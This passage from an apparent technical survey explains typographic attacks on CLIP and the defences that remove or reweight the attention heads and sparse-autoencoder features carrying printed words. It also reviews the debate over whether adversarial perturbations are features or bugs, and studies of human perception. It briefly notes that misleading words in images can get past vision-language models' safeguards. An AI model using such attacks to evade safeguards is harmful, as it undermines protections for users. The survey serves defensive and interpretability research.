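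None of these experiments examines the inside of a current frontier model. The largest model in which researchers traced or changed activations had 13 billion parameters, and such work requires access that companies rarely provide for their leading systems. Larger models may behave differently. In both families where Lietzow and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model was better at giving an object's usual colour despite a conflicting picture. In contrast, *Seeing or Knowing?* found that the gap between controlling written and visual evidence grew with size in all three families it tested. Researchers could still run the rotation, hint and single-animal tests on closed models, and compare log-odds where the provider reports word probabilities.

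## Misleading words in images

A picture of an apple with the word "iPod" on a note stuck to it contains clear evidence for two answers, since the fruit and the word are both in full view. If CLIP classifies the picture as "iPod", it has given more weight to the word. Researchers choose the word and know which patches contain it, so they can trace it through the network more easily than the rabbit in a duck-rabbit image.

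### CLIP learns to read

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed attacking it with written words. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and called such cases typographic attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes several examples. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza". Dollar signs drawn over a poodle activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

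The attacks worked both when CLIP compared images with captions and when Goh and colleagues used linear probes, so the confusion doesn't depend only on the captions. The finance neuron suggests a possible cause, that the encoder uses the same units for a thing and its written name.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) studied whether CLIP's representations of written words and visual concepts can be separated. They suggested that CLIP confuses the two because signs, labels and packaging in its training images often name the thing next to them. To measure the overlap, they printed class names on a white background and used only the image encoder to match photographs to these images of words. The correct word was the closest match for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. These rates were far above chance,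 which was below 0.3%, but well below the 39% and 63% achieved with ordinary captions.

CLIP could also read strings of random letters. Given a picture of a nonsense string, it picked out the matching string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. It had probably never seen most of these strings, so it must be able to recognise letters without relying on a word's meaning.

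### Removing the word from the finished vector

Materzyńska and her colleagues then trained a matrix W to remove written words from CLIP's vectors. They applied it to the image vector u and the caption vector v before comparing them:

score = sim(Wu, Wv)

The "forget to spell" matrix, W, reduced the vectors from 512 entries to 256. Its training rewarded matches among a photograph, its caption and the same photograph with a word printed on it, and penalised matches with the printed word. An extra penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, kept the rows of W close to perpendicular and of length 1, so W could discard some directions without distorting the rest. A second matrix, trained for the opposite purpose, recognised words best when it reduced the vectors to 64 entries.

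With the first matrix, CLIP identified real words printed on photographs 0.2% of the time, down from 63%. Its accuracy at naming the objects in these photographs rose from 33% to 41%. On 180 real photographs of objects with misleading notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy on photographs without added words fell from 57% to 50%, so the matrix also removed some information about objects.

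These results show that when CLIP misreads a picture, its vector for that picture often still contains usable evidence for the object. The matrix is the same for every picture and its only input is the finished vector, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the apple.

### When the word reaches the CLS token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where the word enters that vector. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class at a random position on each. At every layer of five CLIP models of different sizes, they trained two linear probes on the CLS token, one to identify the object and the other the word.

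The object became easier to identify with each layer. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of each model and exceeded 99% at the end. Choosing among 100 printed words is easier than reading in general, so 99% accuracy doesn't mean that CLIP reads almost perfectly. Probes can also learn superficial cues. Another linear classifier perfectly separated pictures with an added word from the originals, but often classed photographs with natural writing as having no text.

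Attention steps generally raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP steps tended to lower it. Attention helps because the CLS token starts as the same vector for every picture and an MLP transforms each token separately, so all information about the picture has to reach the CLS token through attention. The effect of the MLPs is harder to interpret. Hufe and colleagues suggest that they compress or discard information, and found that the CLS vectors usually varied along fewer directions after an MLP step, though two late MLPs had the opposite effect. Lower probe accuracy can also mean that the information remains in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

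### Finding and removing the heads

Since the word has to arrive through attention, the researchers looked for the heads that bring it. They printed words across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each head they measured how much of the CLS token's attention to patches fell on those rows:

T = Σₓ [ Σ_text patches a_t(x) / Σ_all patches a_t(x) ]

Here a_t(x) is the attention to patch t in picture x. If a picture has 14 rows of patches, a head that attends to all of them equally gives the text 2/14, or 14%, of its attention. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All were in the second half of the model, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after the layers that contained them. But a head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score highly, so a high score alone does not show that a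 head is responding to text.

The next step tested what the heads do. To remove a head, the researchers set its contribution to the CLS token to zero and left its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. They built up a set of heads as follows:

1. Rank all heads by T and take the highest one not yet tested.
2. Remove it along with the heads already chosen, and measure accuracy on photographs with and without misleading words.
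3. If accuracy with misleading words doesn't improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy without added words is now at least one percentage point below that of the original model, stop. Otherwise add the head to the set.

The method needs no gradients or retraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. It also includes a simple alternative for comparison, in which a text detector finds the word and a filter blurs it before the unmodified model receives the picture. The last column gives results from a separate test in which the models had to recognise a photographed word from a short list.

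| CLIP model | Heads removed | Objects, no added word | Objects, misleading word | Objects, word blurred | Recognising words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
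| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Removing the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22.06 points and lowered it by less than one point on pictures without them. It recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the words. Blurring recovered more in every model, from 79% to 90%. Some of the remaining loss may occur because the printed word covers part of the object. Neither method can repair that, so blurring's advantage suggests that some effect of the word still reaches the CLS token after the chosen heads are removed.

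The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing attention heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Turning the heads up and down

A head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to pass on. It can go to the CLS token itself, which researchers call an attention sink. Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B and found that more of its weight went to patches when a word was added to a picture. On the original photographs, the weight on patches was either high or low, and the photographs where it was high often contained a watermark or copyright notice.

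The researchers then set this balance by hand in the heads they had chosen. They gave the CLS token a fixed weight α and rescaled the weights on the patches to sum to the rest:

a′_CLS = α

a′_t = a_t · (1 − α) / Σ a_t

Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the CLS token, 0.5 to patches with the word and 0.2 to other patches. Setting α, the CLS token's share, to 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the patches. Those with the word then get 0.071 and the others get 0.029. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective.

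The intervention reduces what the head passes on from all patches, but the ratio of attention between the word and the other patches stays at 5 to 2, so attention doesn't shift to the apple. This makes the model more likely to recognise the apple only if the head's output favours the written word over the object.

### Removing features instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked with SAE features instead of heads. They first asked how many features can control CLIP's output at all. They set one feature at a time to a high value on all patches and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. The steerability of feature f is

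S_f = Σ_w average of (p̃_w − p_w)²

where p_w and p̃_w are the probabilities of word w before and after the change, and the average is over images. If the feature moves all the probability to a single new word, S_f is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words, S_f is about 1/n. The threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to roughly ten words.

Of 12,000 features sampled in the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A "dragon" feature did this, while another spread the probability over words related to helicopters. Joseph and colleagues report that 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers generally pass, as does a similar share of ordinary neurons. Steering features reached about 550 words and steering neurons about 50, but this is because the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Like other steering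 tests, this one doesn't show what a feature normally does.

To defend against typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues looked for features in the last layer that were more active when a picture had a word printed on it. They also included features with similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152, and set them all to zero. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points but raised it from 54% to 79% on Materzyńska's photographs of objects with notes. Accuracy also rose on two other sets of pictures with misleading words, from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 63% to 67% on PAINT.

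Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui, reached 83%, 73% and 66% on the same three sets. Joseph and colleagues claim the best result on PAINT, but that set has only 110 pictures, so a lead of one point amounts to about one picture. Combining the two methods gave 88% on Materzyńska's photographs, more than either achieved alone.

### Finding the heads without labels

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, criticise Dyslexify for needing labelled images and for testing heads one at a time, which they say becomes noisier in deeper models. They also object that a head may attend to a word without passing on anything about it. This is a fair criticism of the score T, which measures only where a head attends. It applies less to the final set of heads, because Hufe and colleagues kept a head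 only if removing it improved accuracy. But if T ranks the heads poorly, the search can still stop before it reaches some of the relevant ones.

Their alternative examines what each head passes on. They trained a network similar to an SAE for each attention layer in the last fifth of the model, with a separate encoder for every head so that each feature belongs to one head. They then scored the features in two ways. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the N images that activate a feature most:

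CS = average of sim(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

A feature for cats gets a high score because it responds to images that resemble one another, but a feature for writing gets a low score because it responds to book covers, watermarks and street signs, which have little in common besides the writing.

The second score measures how much a feature depends on patches with text. Let a_j be the attention to token j and g_j the support that the token's content gives the feature. The head's total contribution is b = Σ a_j g_j, and the effect of paying slightly more attention to token j is

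a_j (g_j − b)

The value is positive if the token supports the feature more than the weighted average does. The researchers kept only positive values and averaged them separately over patches with text (T₁) and without (T₂). The text score, T₁ / (T₁ + T₂), is close to 1 for a feature that depends on text. A head's text score and Clarity Score are the averages of its features' scores. In the late layers of all five models, heads with low Clarity Scores tended to have high text scores.

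Liu and colleagues set α to 1 in the selected heads, so no information from the patches reaches the CLS token through those heads. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models.

| Method | No added word | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify, repeated by Liu and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
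| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Materzyńska's photographs. The new method did better than Dyslexify on most of the sets, though Dyslexify's original figure is the highest for PAINT. The comparison is inexact because the methods were probably tested on slightly different pictures. The percentages for single models fit 160 of Materzyńska's photographs for the new method and 180 for the older ones. The Clarity Score needs no labels or added text, but using it lowered the largest model's accuracy by 3.3 points on pictures without added words.

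As a control, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model and removed each set in the same way. On average, this lowered accuracy with misleading words in three of the five models. Removing the selected heads worked better than removing even the best random set in every model, but in the largest model the best random set weakened the attack almost as well, falling short by only 0.2 points (12.6 against 12.8).

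Further tests showed that the heads respond to the look of writing. Ranking heads by their response to scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same order as ranking them by their response to real words in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar order in ViT-H (0.79). In ViT-B, even a ranking based on a blank strip along the edge of the picture predicted the effect of removing each head about as well as the ranking based on real words. Some of ViT-B's "reading" heads may therefore respond to borders in general. Dyslexify's score may also pick up this response, because it relied on text at the bottom edge.

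### Routing or addition

In the later layers, a few attention heads copy the printed word from the patch tokens to the CLS token. This looks like addition if only the CLS token is examined, because the word is hard to detect there in the early layers. But the patch tokens contained the writing from the start, so the heads' contribution depends on the picture and isn't addition as defined earlier. When Hufe and colleagues printed many different class names on pictures, the same few heads made the model more likely to answer with whichever name was printed. A constant that favoured "iPod" in every picture could not do that. Changing α changes the weight on information already in the image, as in selection.

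Defense-Prefix supports the same conclusion. It inserts a learned vector before the class name in every caption and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In tests by Hufe and colleagues, it raised ViT-L's accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs from 51% to 83%. The image vectors were identical with and without the prefix, so they must already have contained the evidence for the objects, and the new captions gave that evidence more weight.

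CLIP learned the link between the letters "iPod" and the product in training. As with the dog's head and the four legs, whether the model's answer adds something to the image depends on what counts as evidence. In CLIP's training images, a name on a box or a shop sign was often good evidence of what the object was.

### Whether the object reading comes back

Removing the heads makes CLIP worse at reading. ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy at recognising words, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified models where text matters. The models classify images by the object more often because the CLS token receives less information about the written word.

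A higher score for the object doesn't mean that the encoder has found more evidence for it, because cosine similarity divides the object's component by the length of the whole image vector. Suppose the captions for "apple" and "iPod" point in perpendicular directions, and the image vector has a component of 1.0 along the first and 1.2 along the second. The vector's length is √(1.0² + 1.2²) = 1.56, so the similarities are 0.64 and 0.77, and CLIP labels the image "iPod". Removing the "iPod" component raises the similarity for "apple" to 1.0, although the "apple" component has not changed. To find out whether the intervention also strengthens the object reading, researchers could compare the components before and after, without dividing by the vector's length.

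Both explanations are therefore partly right. Removing the attention heads keeps much of the text information from reaching the CLS token, and the model recognizes the object again because the evidence for it was already present. A person who sees both the apple and its label will name the fruit or read the note depending on the question, whereas removing heads reduces the influence of text for every picture and every question.

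Liu and colleagues tried a more flexible version that blocks a head only when its output is unusually large. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the output's size φ on pictures without text, it blocks the head if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

This reduced the average loss on pictures without added words from 1.0 to 0.2 points for heads chosen by Clarity Score, and kept most of the protection. But the heads produce large outputs mainly when a picture contains text, so the model probably still loses the text in pictures where someone might ask about it. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect.

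Models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to their language model, and these tokens still contain the word. Misleading words can also help people get around such models' safeguards. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the encoders of several recent open models, this time setting the chosen heads' output to zero for all tokens, and asked multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% correctly without such words and 49.9% with the easiest kind, which rose only to 52.3% when the heads were removed. In a separate run, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers worked just as well on the easy and medium questions. Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 74.1% to 75.8% on the easy questions, and InternVL3.5 8B hardly changed.

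## Whether small perturbations carry real evidence

An adversarial perturbation can change a model's answer as reliably as a misleading word in the image, but the word is visible evidence for the wrong answer, whereas a viewer can't see why the perturbation works. Suppose a slight change to a photograph of a dog makes a classifier output "cat". The change may contain patterns that are more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, in which case the attacker has added evidence for a cat. Or it may trigger a fault in this particular network and have no connection with cats. Researchers call the first case a "feature" and the second a "bug".

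Measuring the network's activations doesn't separate the two cases, because its internal evidence for "cat" rises in both. The dispute is about whether the pixels that cause the rise are statistically linked to cats in ordinary photographs. If they are, the model is responding to evidence in the image, even though an attacker put it there, as with the "iPod" note on the apple. If they aren't, "cat" comes from an accident in the learned weights, which fits the definition of addition even though only particular pixels trigger it.

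### Early explanations

Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013. They suggested that adversarial images lie in small, improbable regions that ordinary photographs almost never reach, so normal testing would not reveal the errors there. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave almost linearly over short distances and images contain a very large number of pixel values. If a score is w · x, an attacker can change every value by ε in the direction that raises the score. The total change is

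w · δ = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

For a 336 × 336 colour image, this sum has 338,688 terms. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are equally large, their combined effect would typically be about 580 times smaller (the square root of 338,688).

This explains how tiny changes can add up, but not what the weights represent. The direction w might reflect real differences between cats and dogs, or chance patterns in the training sample.

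### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the class. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

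E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the attacker may use:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. An attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

They also analysed a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Vulnerability there comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance, the attacker's and the one that matters for telling the classes apart. A made-up example with two measurements shows how this works. The first measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is much smaller but more reliable, and would identify 98% of the animals by itself, compared with 84%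 for the first. The best classifier multiplies each measurement by its mean divided by its variance:

score = 1 · x₁ + 40 · x₂

A typical dog, at (−1, −0.1), scores −5. If an attacker adds 0.2 to the second measurement, the score becomes −1 + 4 = 3 and the classifier outputs "cat". An attacker who changed only the first measurement would have to add more than 5 to get the same output. The second measurement is non-robust because this attack lowers its average correlation from 0.1 to −0.1, but it is excellent evidence in unaltered pictures.

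Adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to raise its loss, can make the network rely less on such measurements. This may lower its accuracy on ordinary images, because some of those measurements carry real evidence.

### Learning from apparently mislabelled images

To find out whether real perturbations contain features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seemed to have the wrong labels:

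1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. Use projected gradient descent to make a small change that leads a standard classifier to output "cat".
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on a whole set of such images.
5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

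In one version they chose each target at random, so the visible animal in a training image was unrelated to its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. Visible features then predicted the label during training but led to the wrong answer in the test. A network that relied on them would call every dog a cat and score close to zero.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

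| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The argument from these results runs as follows:

1. In the training images, only the perturbations connected a picture with the correct meaning of its label.
2. The new networks nevertheless classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.
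3. Those photographs contained no perturbations, so the patterns that the networks had learned must also occur in ordinary photographs and go with the right classes.
4. The perturbations therefore contained real evidence for their target classes.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because a perturbation towards "cat" may also contain faint traces of features that people use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. They are a less likely explanation for the fixed-rule version, where a faint trace of a visible cat feature would have to compete with a whole visible dog that predicts the same label.

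The account also explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar features, including non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

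In a further experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. For each photograph x, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same final vector as x. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attacks. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features the training images contain.

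### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that fool one network and hardly any other. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten more networks fᵢ trained on the same task. It minimises

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

The first term makes f output "cat", while the second keeps the other ten outputting "dog". Nakkiran tested the resulting images on newly trained networks, then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. In the table, "true label" is the share of unaltered test photographs that the retrained network classified correctly, and "shifted label" is the share that it assigned to the next class, as the rule specifies.

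| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | Retrained: true label | Retrained: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, p = ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, p = ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, p = 2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, p = 2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible animals and almost nothing about the target classes. Training with the standard perturbations did teach a network something about those classes, but with p = ∞ the visible animals still had more influence on what it learned. How much a network learns from perturbations therefore depends on how the attacker makes them.

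Nakkiran's images may still contain features, though. The second term in the formula rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in "dog", so the method may add evidence for a dog as well as remove evidence for a cat. That would help explain why the retrained networks followed the visible animals so closely. It would also make the original network's error look even more like a fault, since f answers "cat" although the image contains what ten similar networks treat as good evidence for "dog".

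Nakkiran also built a task that seems to contain no non-robust features. A network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, and further training made it vulnerable because it memorised the wrong labels.

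Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can invent a function that gives the same values on all natural images and different values on inputs just outside that set. By the formulas above, that function is a useful, non-robust feature, although it reveals nothing about the images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow some constructions that don't match the intuitive idea. They rely instead on the training experiments, in which such a function would not help a network classify new photographs.

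In reply to Nakkiran, they said that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, correcting a network's faults won't make it robust. They also pointed out that networks didn't learn from the perturbations that failed to transfer, as their own account of transfer predicts. The two sides therefore agree that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others from faults, though they differ in emphasis. Neither set of experiments shows how much of a typical perturbation's effect comes from each source.

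### Whether the features help with other tasks

A pattern may predict a label and still seem too artificial to count as evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. They argued that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels.

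They made robust and non-robust versions of two image collections by the vector-matching method described above. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise (diffusion). A linear probe measured how well each network's activations predicted the class. For a set of features g and a training method T, they calculated

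relative usefulness = accuracy after training on g alone / accuracy after training on full images

and took the lowest value across the four methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. With labels alone, as in the earlier work, the two had been almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.82. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the non-robust features scored 0.65 with labels but no more than 0.14 with contrastive or diffusion training.

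Adversarial examples showed a similar pattern. Those made for a ResNet-50 trained with labels often fooled other architectures also trained with labels. They rarely fooled a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, so transfer depended more on the training method than on the architecture.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Their experiment supports the claim that these features have narrow uses, but it is a harsh test of whether they are evidence of the class. The non-robust images mostly look like the unrelated pictures they started from, so a network trained to fill in hidden patches learns about those pictures. Without labels to indicate that a faint pattern matters, the network may discard the pattern. An image can therefore contain information about the class that the network cannot use after that kind of training.

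Li and colleagues also questioned whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images had low accuracy under a stronger attack, falling to 0.23% in one case that used contrastive learning. So some of the vulnerability must come from how networks learn, as Nakkiran's black and white images also suggest.

### What the features might be

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A whisker covers few pixels, so an attacker can imitate or erase its traces with small changes, but it is still ordinary evidence of a cat. Non-robust features might instead respond to patterns unrelated to the visible animal, such as regularities left by the way someone collected the photographs. Such patterns could predict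 the class within one collection and be useless elsewhere. Training on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and testing on other CIFAR-10 images can't distinguish these possibilities.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about non-robust features to medical images, where doctors may want to know whether a classifier relies on anatomy or on patterns they can't recognise. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. We would expect such errors if these features are real but imperfect evidence, since a pattern that usually indicates a cat will sometimes occur in a photograph of a dog.

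*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats features and bugs as two types of adversarial example. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a third explanation, the overlap between feature directions inside the network.

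### Testing people with brief glimpses

If perturbations contain evidence about cats, people might respond to it too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They gave each of ten convolutional networks an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations to fool all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice. Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

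Any noise could make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. Turning it over kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the picture.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect in an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rates were 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The difference persisted with unlimited time, which suggests that the perturbation may have hidden useful details of the animal.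 That would cause more errors without providing any evidence for the other animal.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. Their eight experiments included abstract patterns that networks recognise as objects, coloured static, and pictures of real things with altered pixels. They reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

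That measure counts people, not answers. In one experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed by this method. They reanalysed the data to find the average share of images on which people and networks agreed:

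| Images | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with all labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
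| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network was above chance throughout, but it often depended on the alternatives. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract patterns with four possible labels each. Agreement was 50% when the alternatives were random, but fell to 28.5%, close to the chance level of 25%, when all the options shared a visible property with the pattern. For example, the network had labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives included a table lamp and a missile. People seem to have used colours and curves to rule out unlikely labels. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

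Most of these images are also a poor test of barely visible changes. The abstract patterns have no original object to compete with, and the altered corners sometimes look like small pictures of the target. In a well-known example, a network labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in it, because the change to each pixel is too small. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight could explain the difference between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also make errors when the change is easy to see, such as a different colour or an unusual pose.

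### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations without hurrying people. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same original object, so even a weak influence from the perturbations can affect the choice. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the maximum change per pixel value ranged from 2 to 16.

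| Comparison | Shift from chance (95% interval) | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like for the networks | 3–5 points | One version is sharper |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points | One version looks more distorted |
| The same object perturbed towards "cat" or towards a third class | 5–7 points | The question makes little sense to people |

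The third comparison is the most convincing. Some people judged which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The researchers also asked about the other target class for the same pair, and the answers changed with the question. A general preference for the clearer or less distorted picture can't explain that change.

The shift grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was detectable even at the smallest size. In the third comparison, with a change of 2, people chose the version predicted by the networks 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. In log-odds, these are shifts of about 0.08 and 1.76, so the network's shift was roughly 20 times as large. Inattentive participants would pull the human percentage towards 50%, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

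Perturbations from some networks affected people more than those from others. When participants compared images perturbed using a convolutional network with images perturbed using an attention-based network, they tended to say that the attention-based versions looked more like the target. Those perturbations also followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with this difference (0.16). The effect on people may therefore come partly from slight changes to outlines, which fits the idea that non-robust features include small parts of visible things.

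### Stronger effects from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by computing the perturbations with adversarially trained networks. They used ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received, and limited the total change to each picture, measured as straight-line distance (p = 2). People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

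With perturbation size limited to 30, images altered using a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. The effect therefore depends on which pixels change and how, not on the amount of change alone.

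However, the changes are not tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image would change every value by 0.077, or about 20 on a 0-to-255 scale. The attacker can also concentrate the change where it matters, for instance by drawing an eye or an ear. Since most people no longer gave the original answer, these pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

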